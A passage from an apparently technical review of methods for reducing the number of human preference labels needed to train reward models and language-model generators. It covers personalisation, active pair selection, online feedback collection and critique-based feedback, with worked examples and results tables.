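GPT-4o supplied all of these labels because PReF needs many users to judge the same pairs, which PRISM's participants had not done. It simulated the participants from their written profiles and made about 110,000 choices. A new user's five or ten labels determine six weights, while the base functions were fitted to tens of thousands of choices by other simulated users. Kirk and colleagues found that GPT-4o simulates individuals poorly. The results therefore show how quickly PReF can learn the preferences of users simulated by GPT-4o.

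### Real users and unusual tastes

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons to fit their reward function and another 15 between GPT-4o's usual answer and a version rewritten to suit them. The rewritten answers won 67 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval from 57 to 77 per cent. The experiment did not test rewritten answers chosen without the volunteer's comparisons, so part of the advantage may come from changes that most people would like.

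Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested *LoRe*, a close relative of PReF, on real PRISM labels. They learned base functions from 643 participants and fitted weights for 643 others, who had provided about four comparisons each. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) retested LoRe alongside PAL, an earlier method, and VRF, their own, in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. *EXACT* (2026) instead fitted a separate reward model to each of ten participants with LoRA, using three language models.

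| Source | Comparisons per new user | Accuracy with one reward model for everyone | Accuracy with personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% (LoRe) |
| Lee and colleagues | About 10 | 60.2% | 59.7% (LoRe), 60.8% (PAL), 61.6% (VRF) |
| *EXACT* | About 20 in total | Not tested | 49.6%, 54.8% and 58.9% (separate reward models) |

LoRe's ten-point gain disappeared in the later test, and the cause is unclear. Bose and colleagues used frozen features from an existing reward model, while Lee and colleagues trained a network with only 0.6 billion parameters. But size can't be the whole explanation, because VRF scored only 61.2 per cent on new users with an 8-billion-parameter network. Until someone explains the difference, the safer assumption is that ten real comparisons improve predictions of a person's choices by a point or two at most.

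Personal labels can also make predictions worse. Lee and colleagues tested PReF on PersonalLLM, a dataset of artificial users whose tastes are mixtures of ten existing reward models. In the version with the most varied tastes, each user mostly follows one of the ten. PReF was right 94.4 per cent of the time for users in its training data, who had 45 labels each, but only 81.1 per cent for new users with nine. A single reward model for all users scored 90.5 per cent on the new users. VRF, which draws on patterns shared across users and allows for uncertainty about each user, reached 95.1 per cent.

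Other methods have failed in the same way. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), two systems that combine several reward models became less accurate after adapting to 50 examples from an artificial user. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) found that a reward model trained on one user's data was worse at choosing among drafts of a product review than one trained on all users' data. A developer can guard against this by setting aside some of the user's comparisons and keeping the general reward model unless the personal one predicts them better. With only ten labels in all, however, this check is very noisy.

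More labels don't help if a person cares about something that no base function measures. The base functions in the study with volunteers came from simulated users with different preferences about seven traits of an answer, such as length, formality and humour. Some volunteers preferred the personalised answer almost every time, but others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the seven traits may have left out what the second group cared about.

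## Which pairs should people be asked to compare?

A generator can produce candidate pairs far faster than people can label them. Ten answers to one prompt make 45 pairs, so 500 such prompts make 22,500. A team that can collect only 500 labels has to choose among these pairs, either at random or by active selection, which means estimating how much each label would improve the reward model. Researchers disagree about whether those estimates should favour pairs of outputs that are nearly tied or far apart.

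### Directions the labels have not explored

D-optimal selection takes its rule from the Fisher information. For a linear reward, let x be the list of differences between two outputs' features, and p the predicted chance that a person picks the first output. One label then adds p(1 − p)xxᵀ to the information matrix M. The weights that remain plausible after fitting form an ellipsoid, whose volume shrinks in proportion to 1/√(det M). Adding one more label gives

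det(M + p(1 − p)xxᵀ) = det M · [1 + p(1 − p) · xᵀM⁻¹x].

The best next pair is therefore the one with the largest p(1 − p) · xᵀM⁻¹x. The first factor, p(1 − p), measures how unpredictable the choice is. The second is the variance of the predicted reward gap, which is large when the outputs differ in a direction that earlier labels give little information about.

Suppose a reward has two features, length and humour. Earlier labels provide 20 units of information about the weight on length and 1 unit about the weight on humour, so det M is 20. The current weight estimates are 1 for length and 0 for humour.

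| Pair | Difference in length | Difference in humour | Predicted chance of picking the first | Determinant after the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 73% | 20.2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 50% | 25.0 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 98% | 20.6 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 50% | 40.0 |

Pair A adds little because the weight of length is already well known. The answers in B differ in humour as much as those in C, but the difference in length makes the choice in C almost certain. D is the best pair because its larger difference in humour gives more information about the weight of humour. But this calculation relies on the current estimates. If the true weight of humour is 3, people will pick the funnier answer in D 99.8 per cent of the time, and the label will be far less informative than predicted.

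In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) extended the rule to a non-linear reward model. They fed embeddings (a language model's numerical summaries of a prompt and answer) into a small network with three hidden layers, and applied the formula to its last hidden layer's outputs. Finding the best set of several hundred pairs among 20,000 would take too long, so they scored each pair by how fast the determinant changes with that pair's weight when all the candidates are included. This scoring is quick, but two near-duplicate pairs get nearly the same score, so a batch can contain both.

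Each round of the experiment started with 500 prompts. A gold reward model labelled a batch of 125 to 1,000 pairs, and the network was then retrained. The other selection rules tested included choosing pairs at random, choosing those with predicted preferences closest to 50–50, choosing those with the largest predicted gap in reward, and maximising the determinant without the factor p(1 − p). The embeddings came from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets.

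Shen and colleagues measured how well each reward model ranked 500 answers to the same prompt, and how highly the gold model scored the reward model's top-ranked answer. D-optimal selection did best on both measures, and its results varied less across five seeds than those of the other rules. It also did better with smaller batches, which allowed more frequent updates to the network's estimates. Retraining with 10,000 labels took a few minutes, so frequent updates add little time compared with the time people spend labeling.

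All the rules improved when the pairs could combine answers to different prompts. This raised the number of possible comparisons from 22,500 to about 25 million, giving the rules many more feature differences to choose from. These pairs may suit people less well than a gold model, which can score a recipe and a poem separately and compare the numbers. A person has to decide what it would mean for one to be better than the other.

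The method also needs informative embeddings, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, because a difference that isn't reflected in any feature doesn't affect the determinant. Liu and colleagues add that nobody has fully studied how well such local approximations work for deep reward models.

### The case for near-ties

D-optimal selection tries to pin down all the weights, but a reward model used for ranking only needs the order of the outputs. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that labels should go to pairs whose order is still in doubt. Suppose the estimated gap is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole interval lies above zero, so the order is settled. The second interval includes zero. Their greedy rule picks the pair with the largest value of

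half-width of the interval − size of the estimated gap.

The first pair scores −1 and the second 0.3, so the second gets the next label.

An artificial example shows how many labels this can save. There are d pairs, each depending on a different weight. Every gap is 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. A rule that always labels the pair with the least certain gap spreads its labels almost evenly and needs about d/ε² of them, ignoring constants and logarithms. D-optimal selection would also spread them evenly. The greedy rule stops labelling the easy pairs once their order is clear, so it needs only about d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these expressions come to 10,000 and 200.

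Zhao and Jun also give a guarantee for a second, more elaborate method, which orders every pair in the pool correctly with probability at least 1 − δ. The main term in its label count is

ρ = min over allocations of [max over pairs of (variance of the predicted gap / gap²)],

where an allocation is a way of dividing the labels among the pairs. They proved that any method with the same reliability needs at least 8κρ · log(1/(2.4δ)) labels on average, where κ is the value of p(1 − p) at the largest true gap. The main term therefore can't be improved by more than a constant and logarithms when the gaps are bounded.

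The guarantee has other terms, though, and one grows with the square of the number of features. With 4,096 features, the method's warm-up alone would require more than 20 billion labels. In their simulation, Zhao and Jun used only five labels per feature for the warm-up.

Their greedy rule also did well on recorded human choices. They trained a linear head on frozen features from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and requested labels from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, 50 at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, the greedy rule gave higher held-out accuracy than five alternatives. D-optimal selection started well but then stopped improving. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the smallest estimated gap and ignores the interval, started slowly but nearly caught up. They also used the trained reward models to choose the best of eight new answers. Two larger reward models gave the highest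 scores to answers chosen by the models trained with the greedy rule, but the lead over D-optimal selection was small and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

Picking near-ties without regard to the interval can fail badly. In Zhao and Jun's simulation with 100 pairs and 15 features, the two items in each of the 40 closest pairs differed in almost the same direction. Uncertainty sampling used most of its labels on those pairs, which gave too little information about the other directions to settle many easy pairs. It did far worse than choosing pairs at random.

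### How people answer close calls

People may answer near-ties carelessly or inconsistently, and the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* wavered over slight preferences. Inconsistency alone doesn't undermine the case for asking about close pairs, because the Bradley–Terry model already predicts an even split on them. A label on such a pair is worth 0.25 units of information with that randomness included.

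Near-ties are less informative when people are less attentive than the model assumes. If Xing's attention factor is 0.1 for two similar answers, a near-tie gives only one thirty-sixth as much information as a pair with an obvious difference on which 90 per cent of people agree. People who can't see a relevant difference may also choose by length or style, and a selection rule that keeps asking about such pairs will fill the dataset with those choices.

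Exact ties are worse still. Zhao and Jun assume that every pair has a right order, but Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, point out that active learning often assumes a single true label, which human judgements don't have. When people have firm preferences but are evenly split, the fitted gap stays near zero, so the greedy rule would keep choosing the same pair.

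A mistake on a near-tie also does little harm. If the true rewards of two outputs differ by 0.05, choosing the worse one loses only 0.05 of reward, but learning which is better takes about 300 times as many labels as when they differ by 1. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should rank all the outputs correctly, including those below the best. That matters for reinforcement learning, which uses the scores of ordinary outputs as well as excellent ones, but it isn't a reason to count every pair equally.

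The best evidence against the objection comes from Zhao and Jun's experiment with human labels, where their rule performed best despite any carelessness in those labels. Most other evidence relies on simulated mistakes, which *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) criticises in earlier work on fallible annotators. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) does make errors more likely on harder items, and found that accurate assessments of the labellers improved the results considerably. But in its test based on real crowdworkers, only 9.6 per cent of the possible answers came from the workers, and a fitted noise model supplied the rest.

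A team can choose labellers as well as pairs. Liu and colleagues describe methods that give each labeller a reliability factor, which multiplies the reward gap. On a close pair, doubling the factor makes a label about four times as informative, so the most reliable people should get the hardest comparisons.

### The case for wide gaps

In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar found that pairs with large differences can work better when labels are scarce. For each prompt, they generated N answers with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, used a gold reward model to identify the best, and paired it with a random one of the others. They then trained a linear head on frozen features. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 ordinary pairs with N = 2.

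A larger N widens the reward gaps between answers, so a small error in the fitted reward is less likely to reverse their order. It also concentrates the comparisons on the best answers and covers the rest less well. With enough data, coverage matters more than wide gaps. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. On the language-model data, smaller N caught up with larger N but didn't surpass it.

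How much labour this saves depends on how someone finds the best answer. Pukdee and colleagues suggest a knockout tournament, which takes 15 comparisons for 16 answers. They give the number as log₂ N, or four, but that is the number of rounds. At 15 comparisons each, 2,048 pairs would require 30,720 human judgements, far more than the 8,192 they replace. The approach saves labour if people can pick the best of 16 at a glance, as they might with images, or if a partly trained reward model can predict which answers are far apart.

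Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested the second possibility on a large scale. Thirty language models answered each prompt. A set of small networks predicted the reward of every answer, and their disagreement was used as a measure of uncertainty. A selection rule picked two answers to each prompt, a large language model judged them, and the networks learned from its judgements before the next batch. Once every prompt had a pair, the team trained a new reward model on the dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2. They also used the pairs to tune an 8-billion-parameter generator by direct preference optimisation (DPO) and averaged its scores on four tests.

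The table shows gains over the untrained starting model, in percentage points. Melikidze and colleagues consider a difference meaningful if it is at least 2 points for reward models or 0.8 points for generators.

| Rule | Pair chosen for each prompt | Answers judged | Reward-model gain | Generator gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | 2 | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four and a random other | 4 | 28.7 | 3.6 |
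| MaxMin | Best and worst of all | 30 | 31.8 | 11.1 |
| DeltaQwen | Answers from a large and a small Qwen model | 0 | 10.0 | 13.7 |
| InfoMax | Most uncertain outcome | 2 | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two answers likely to be best | 2 | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong answer and its closest rival | 2 | 23.0 | 1.6 |
| DRTS | One answer likely to be best, one likely to be worst | 2 | 31.2 | 12.7 |
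| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible gap | 2 | 33.9 | 12.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues' own rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, did well on both tests. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB, which come from research on finding the best option quickly, found good answers. But they often paired two good answers, and the resulting datasets were worse than random ones on both tests. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that comparing answers that differ widely in quality gives a less noisy signal than comparing close ones.

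Simple rules were hard to beat on individual tests. DeltaQwen needs no judgements because it assumes that the large model's answer is better, and it produced the best generator. That generator's advantage disappeared when the team replaced DPO with two other training methods. DeltaQwen's reward model was by far the worst, probably because every pair came from the same two models. Random pairs gave a reward model within 2 points of InfoMax and 3.4 points of DRTS.

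Active selection also reduced the number of labels needed much more for generators than for reward models. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better generator than 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match the full dataset without active selection. For generators, most of the advantage over random pairs came from two of the four tests. On AlpacaEval 2, which tends to reward length, generators gained 28.1 points with DeltaUCB and 7.7 with random pairs. On an instruction-following test, random pairs did as well as DeltaUCB, with gains of 2.8 and 2.5 points.

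The experiment doesn't settle the dispute over near-ties when people do the labeling. A language model supplied the labels, and the experiment didn't include Zhao and Jun's rule, which, unlike InfoMax, takes the estimated gap into account. The answers also came from models ranging from very weak to strong, so random pairs already included many wide gaps. Answers from a single model would span a narrower range.

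*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit from active selection when the generator changes during labelling. It tested only one rule, which picked uncertain prompts and then filtered pairs by their reward gap. The paper's explanation is that modern models start with strong preferences and produce a rich pool of answers, so a selection rule has less to add.

### Pairs that matter to the trained generator

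The table shows that the best pairs for a reward model need not be the best for a generator. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, worked out mathematically what a generator needs when DPO trains it on n labels. The loss in final performance, after the KL penalty, is roughly proportional to

tr(GΣ⁻¹) / n.

The matrix Σ measures how much information the chosen pairs provide about each of the generator's parameters, and G measures how strongly each parameter affects the generator's output probabilities. The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Han and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds that both contain this expression, so a selection rule that makes it small is close to the best possible, apart from constants. The proof requires large enough samples and a generator that can represent the ideal solution.

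Suppose two parameters have values of 9 and 1 in G, and each pair gives information about only one of them. If a share q of the labels goes to the first, the trace is 9/q + 1/(1 − q). An even split, which D-optimal selection would choose if all the outcomes were equally uncertain, gives 20. Giving three quarters of the labels to the first parameter gives 16, so the same performance takes 20 per cent fewer labels. Errors in the second parameter matter less because they hardly change what the generator writes.

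The ideal allocation of comparisons depends on the final generator, which doesn't exist yet. Han and colleagues used the starting generator instead and proved that this works well if training doesn't move it far. In simulations with 12 features, their rule reduced the performance loss by 4 to 44 per cent relative to Dope, a determinant-based rule, and by 58 to 61 per cent relative to a one-batch version of ActiveDPO. Concentrating comparisons on the starting generator's most common outputs worked badly.

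They also tuned GPT-2-large to continue film reviews positively, using 175 comparisons chosen from a pool of 1,000. At a given KL divergence, their pairs led to more positive text than the first 175 pairs in the pool. Their rule also did better in a test on Anthropic's data, but that test used at least 80,400 comparisons, half of those available. Neither language-model test compared the rule with another active one, so the evidence that it beats simpler forms of selection comes from the simulations.

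### Learning the strength of a preference

Another way to save labels is to record more than the choice. Agreement between several people shows how large a reward gap is, which a single vote can't. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used such signals without assuming an exact relation between agreement and reward. They sorted small groups of comparisons from strongest to weakest preference and trained the reward model to reproduce that order.

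For two comparisons, let s be the reward gap in favour of the chosen answer where the preference is stronger, and w the gap where it is weaker. The model assigns the recorded choices and their order the probability

[eˢ / (eˢ + eʷ + 1)] · [eʷ / (eʷ + 1)].

With s = 2 and w = 1, this is 0.49. Swapping the two values, so that the weaker preference has the larger gap, lowers it to 0.22. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss would be the same in both cases, because it accounts only for whether each chosen answer scores higher. For a group with a single comparison, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry.

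Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset in which four crowdworkers from a pool of 227 judged each pair of chatbot answers. Using the workers' agreement to measure preference strength raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over the Bradley–Terry baseline, averaged over 30 seeds. The method matched the baseline's final score with about 30 per cent fewer pairs.

Other signals were less useful. People often decide faster when their preference is strong, and in simulations that assumed this, using response times reduced the data needed by 17 to 39 per cent. On MultiPref, response times didn't help, even when compared only within the same worker. The workers also had to explain and categorise their choices, so the recorded times may not reflect how long they spent deciding. Asking them directly whether a preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, a gain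 that could easily be due to chance.

The 30 per cent saving is in the number of pairs, and each pair had four judgements. This helps a team that already collects several judgements per pair to check quality. A team that collects only one would need 2,800 judgements for 700 pairs instead of 1,000 judgements for 1,000 pairs, and Kaufmann and colleagues didn't test whether collecting those extra judgements on new pairs would have worked better.

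## Does collecting comparisons during training reduce the number needed?

Choosing pairs from a fixed pool can't supply comparisons of outputs that the generator hasn't learned to produce yet. Suppose a generator's original answers run from 50 to 150 words, and people prefer the longer ones. A reward model fitted to these comparisons learns to score longer answers higher. Optimisation then pushes the generator towards 400-word answers, which people would find too long, but the dataset has no answers of that length. Another 10,000 comparisons of the original answers would only add evidence that longer answers are better.

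Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) give a general form of this argument in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The best-fitting reward model depends on which outputs people compared, so the model that best fits the original outputs usually isn't the best fit for the optimised generator's outputs. Training can therefore miss the best generator no matter how many labels people give the original outputs.

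Old labels also include few choices between two good answers. Bai and colleagues found that one reward model was 74 per cent accurate on comparisons of outputs from their early generators, 70 per cent on those from best-of-n selection, and 67 per cent on those from generators already tuned by reinforcement learning. Output quality rose in the same order, so the model was least accurate when comparing the better answers that a generator produces late in training.

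Online collection deals with both problems by asking people to compare the current generator's outputs while training continues.

### Fresh labels and old ones

The best evidence from real labellers is a controlled test by Bai and colleagues. They trained two 52-billion-parameter generators with identical settings, one on about 44,000 comparisons of early outputs and the other on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the generator trained on the mixture. The test used only one dataset size, so it doesn't show how many labels the fresher data saved. The benefit also depends on the task. Ziegler and colleagues, who collected their summarisation labels during training, found no advantage in doing so for their simpler style tasks.

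Reinforcement learning makes a generator's outputs less varied, which could leave labellers comparing near-duplicates. Bai and colleagues partly avoided this by collecting comparisons from several versions of the generator at once.

Old labels are worth keeping when new ones are collected during training. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labelling and training, using a gold reward model to label answers to 1,000 instructions in each round. Reward models trained on the labels from all rounds so far led to much better generators than those trained on only the latest round or on a fixed-size sample. Most methods gained little after the third round. The total number of labels grew with each round, so part of the improvement may come from having more data rather than newer data.

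A cheaper option is to reweight the old labels. Ackermann and colleagues give each comparison a weight of

(new probability of A × new probability of B) / (original probability of A × original probability of B),

so that pairs the current generator is likely to produce count for more. On a summarisation task with a gold reward model, their method raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter generator against reference summaries from 62.9 to 73.6 per cent without any new labels.

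Reweighting probably explains only a small part of that gain. The method also measures the KL penalty from the most recent generator instead of the original, which lets the generator move further. In a test with a single seed, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent, and the full method reached 71.7. The weights were almost equal, because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 to keep a few pairs from dominating. A pair that had become e¹⁰⁰ times as likely counted at most about 1.1 times as much.

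Researchers also use "online" for optimisation that needs no new human labels. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained a preference model on a fixed dataset and used it to judge fresh outputs from the generator. At the same KL divergence, training the generator on these judgements generally worked better than training it directly on the answers in the dataset. A fair test of online label collection therefore has to use fresh outputs for optimisation in every method it compares.

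### An update after every 64 choices

*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, published in March 2026 by Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, meets that condition. The generator was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been trained on example answers but not on preferences. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices acted as the labeller. The team had 200,000 training prompts, on subjects from coding to creative writing, and used each for one comparison, in batches of 64.

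They compared four methods, each with a reward model that started from the same network as the generator.

| Method | Source of the labelled outputs | Pair labelled | When training happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Original generator | Random | Once, after all the choices |
| Periodic | Latest generator, replaced every 400 batches | Random | From scratch, after every 400 batches |
| Online | Current generator | Random two of 16 outputs | After every batch |
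| Information-directed exploration | Current generator | The two of 16 outputs on which an ensemble disagrees most | After every batch |

Four hundred batches contain 25,600 choices, so the periodic method still uses the original generator's outputs at 20,000 choices. Retraining more often would keep the labels more up to date, but each round trains both models from scratch. The online method instead makes small adjustments to the existing models.

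It also gets more use out of each label. After a batch of choices, the generator learns from the labelled pairs and from the outputs that the updated reward model scores highest and lowest among the 16. The generator is then updated again on 64 other prompts, using only the reward model's scores. In total, it trains on up to 256 pairs for 64 choices.

According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Their remedy is a small positive term, ε, which they call an affirmative nudge. If p is the predicted chance that output A beats output B, the update changes the log-probability of A with strength

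p − ½ + ε.

Suppose p is 0.7. Without the extra term, the update raises A's probability and lowers B's, each with strength 0.2. With the term and an ε of 0.05, it raises A's with strength 0.25 and lowers B's with strength 0.15. This may help because lowering B's probability doesn't determine which other outputs become more likely, and some of them may be nonsense. The extra term shifts the balance towards outputs the generator has just produced. Asghari and colleagues show that the term prevents the collapse, but they don't test why. Lowering the learning rate or going back to a version from before the collapse gave worse results.

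### Asking where a hundred reward models disagree

The fourth method adds an ensemble of 100 small networks on top of the reward model's main network, which they all share. Together they add less than 5 per cent to its parameters. Each member is the sum of two parts, one fixed at its random starting weights and one trained on the choices. The trained parts learn to cancel the random differences on outputs similar to those already labelled, but the differences remain on unfamiliar outputs, so the members disagree there.

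Sixteen outputs make 120 pairs. For each pair, every member of the ensemble predicts the chance that the first output wins, and the labeller receives the pair with the largest variance in these predictions. Suppose all the members predict 50 per cent for one pair, while for another, half predict 10 per cent and half predict 90. The average is 50 per cent both times, but the variance is zero for the first pair and 0.16 for the second. The rule therefore avoids pairs that every member predicts to be near-ties, whereas uncertainty sampling would pick them.

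In one example, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair with the least disagreement is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most is "positive" and "Neutral". Choosing two outputs at random would often waste a label on two versions of the same answer.

### What updating and exploration each contribute

Asghari and colleagues measured each generator's win rate against the original Gemma on 1,000 new prompts, with the simulated labeller as judge. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, information-directed exploration matched the win rate of offline training with 200,000. This tenfold reduction comes from online updating and exploration together.

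The paper plots its results as curves and doesn't state how much each part of the method saves on its own. The periodic and online methods both beat offline training, but neither matched exploration, as The Weekly Salt's review *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* notes. The online method and exploration differ in how they choose pairs and in the shape of the reward model's head. Since the new head didn't help the other methods, most of the difference between these two can be credited to how exploration chooses pairs.

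The gain from online updating is harder to interpret because the online method combines fresh labels, frequent updates, the affirmative nudge and extra training on unlabelled pairs. Fresh labels alone weren't enough, since training collapsed without the nudge, and a version that trained the generator directly on the choices, with no reward model, did only somewhat better than offline training.

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) ran an independent test with smaller generators in *AERO*. Their passive baseline applies DPO to two random outputs from the current generator. SEA, an earlier method, uses an ensemble to choose pairs and to label some of them. AERO, their own method, sends a prompt to the labeller only if the ensemble members disagree about which of 20 answers is best. The table gives final win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, with the number of labels in brackets.

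| Generator | Before training | Passive DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.1% | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.1% | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.7% | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

With Llama-3-8B, AERO reached 40.6 per cent after 6,600 labels, about a sixth of the number passive DPO used to reach the same level. That figure comes from a single run. Passive DPO also has no reward model, so the saving can't all be attributed to exploration. AERO needed about a third fewer labels than SEA, which also explores, to get the same result. On Llama-3.2-1B, the difference between AERO and SEA was well within the error.

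Singhal and colleagues also tested the effect of AERO's choice of prompts by sending the same share of prompts to the labeller at random and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. With random selection, the average win rate over three seeds was lower at every label count. However, the labels came from a reward model that never made random errors, so the test doesn't show how well AERO would work with inconsistent human labels.

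Exploration can also waste labels if it compares the wrong outputs. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, analysed methods that favour outputs whose reward is uncertain relative to a reference. Suppose output A has a reward of 1 and serves as the reference, while B and C have rewards of 0. Since nobody has compared B or C with A, both look promising, and the generator produces them almost exclusively. Labellers then repeatedly compare B with C, which doesn't show how either compares with A.

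Li and Yan proved that one such method has at least a 16 per cent chance of staying in this trap for ½e^(R/β) rounds, where R is the largest reward allowed and β is the strength of the KL penalty. If R/β is 10, that is about 11,000 rounds. Comparing each new output with one from the original generator doesn't always help, because if the original is poor, the new output nearly always wins and the label adds little. Li and Yan propose comparing outputs from successive versions of the generator, and their guarantee covers a simplified setting with a fixed list of outputs and no prompts. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) uses past comparisons to calculate a bonus for uncertain regions, and reports better results than strong baselines.

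The ensemble rule in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* is less prone to this problem because it measures uncertainty about the pair itself. But it can select only from the 16 outputs that the current generator produces, so annotators can't label a good kind of answer that never appears among them.

### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also predict that their method with 1 million labels would match offline training with 1 billion. They fitted the curve

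w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates of each method, where n is the number of choices and a and b are constants. At n = a, the win rate is 50 per cent, the same as no improvement. Each doubling of n then multiplies the remaining losses, 1 − w, by 2^(−b), so a method with a larger b improves faster.

Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline labels, N, that would match n online labels:

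N = a_offline · (n / a_online)^(b_online / b_offline).

The reported figures imply that the ratio of the two exponents is about 2.2. Going from 20,000 to 1 million online labels is a 50-fold increase, while the matching offline count increases 5,000-fold, from about 200,000 to 1 billion, and log 5,000 / log 50 is about 2.2. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at 1 million labels would be about 230-fold instead of 1,000-fold, so small errors in the fitted exponents have a large effect on the forecast.

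The data ended at 200,000 choices, but the forecast extends to five times that number for the online method and 5,000 times for the offline one. It also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100 per cent. If Ackermann and colleagues are right, offline training may level off below that, because its labels never cover the later outputs. No number of offline labels could then match an online win rate above that level, and the ratio would be meaningless. The online method might also level off, which would make the forecast too optimistic.

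Offline training is also the easiest of the three baselines to beat. A company that already collects new comparisons every few weeks, as Bai and colleagues' approach allows, would save fewer labels by switching, but nobody has shown how many fewer at a scale of a million labels.

The larger uncertainty is whether even the tenfold saving would hold with people. One Gemini-based reward model supplied all the choices and judged the results, so the experiment couldn't show whether the generator had learned to exploit that model's mistakes. The simulated labeller also applied one fixed set of preferences and answered immediately. Collecting 20,000 choices from people in batches of 64 would mean 313 rounds of waiting, or about 52 hours at ten minutes a round. Vendors that take several weeks to deliver labels couldn't work this way at all. Asghari and colleagues say they don't give enough detail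 to reproduce the results, so outside researchers can test the general approach but not the exact method.

### Feedback in words

A written critique can explain what is wrong with an answer, which a comparison can't do. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested whether critiques reduce the number of outputs an expert has to judge. A stronger language model acted as the expert, critiquing each output and scoring it from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.1 judged short stories written by Qwen3-8B in one experiment, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged plans that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for AI safety experiments in the other.

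The proxy reward model was a copy of the model being trained, which also wrote a critique before giving a score. Training in the first version of the method went as follows:

1. The generator trains against the proxy for 50 steps.
2. The expert judges 100 new outputs. If their scores haven't clearly fallen, training continues.
3. If the scores have fallen, over-optimisation has begun. Training stops, and the expert critiques fresh outputs.
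4. A language model turns some of these critiques into new grading instructions for the proxy, and training resumes.

The second version fine-tunes the proxy on the expert's critiques and scores. These proxies withstood optimisation better, so Ye and Benton updated them at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps instead of waiting for a decline.

They measured success as a share of the improvement from training directly on the expert's own scores. For the stories, that training took roughly 150,000 judgements. An unmodified proxy achieved 8 per cent of the improvement for stories and 39 per cent for experiment plans.

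| Method | Stories: share of improvement | Stories: expert judgements | Plans: share of improvement | Plans: expert judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New grading instructions | Up to 35% | About 3,000 (50 times fewer) | About 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, small batches | About 80% | 3,000, then 1,500 per update (up to 20 times fewer) | 100% | 3,000, then 1,500 per update (10 times fewer) |
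| Fine-tuning, large batches | 100% | 20,000, then 10,000 per update (3 times fewer) | 100% | 6,000, then 3,000 per update |

Giving the proxy new instructions helped with stories but did no better than the unmodified proxy on plans. This version used most of its expert judgements to detect over-optimisation and choose between sets of instructions. Fine-tuning worked on both tasks, but it needed a large first batch because training on a few critiques made the story proxy agree less with the expert.

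Later proxies also worked better for training than the first one. Ye and Benton retrained the story generator from the start against proxies from different rounds. Training against the second or third proxy recovered the full improvement, but training against the first, which had learned only from the original generator's stories, did not. All three agreed with the expert about equally well on early stories, but the later proxies agreed better on stories produced after several hundred steps of training. The later proxies had also learned from more critiques, so learning from newer stories may not be the only reason they did better.

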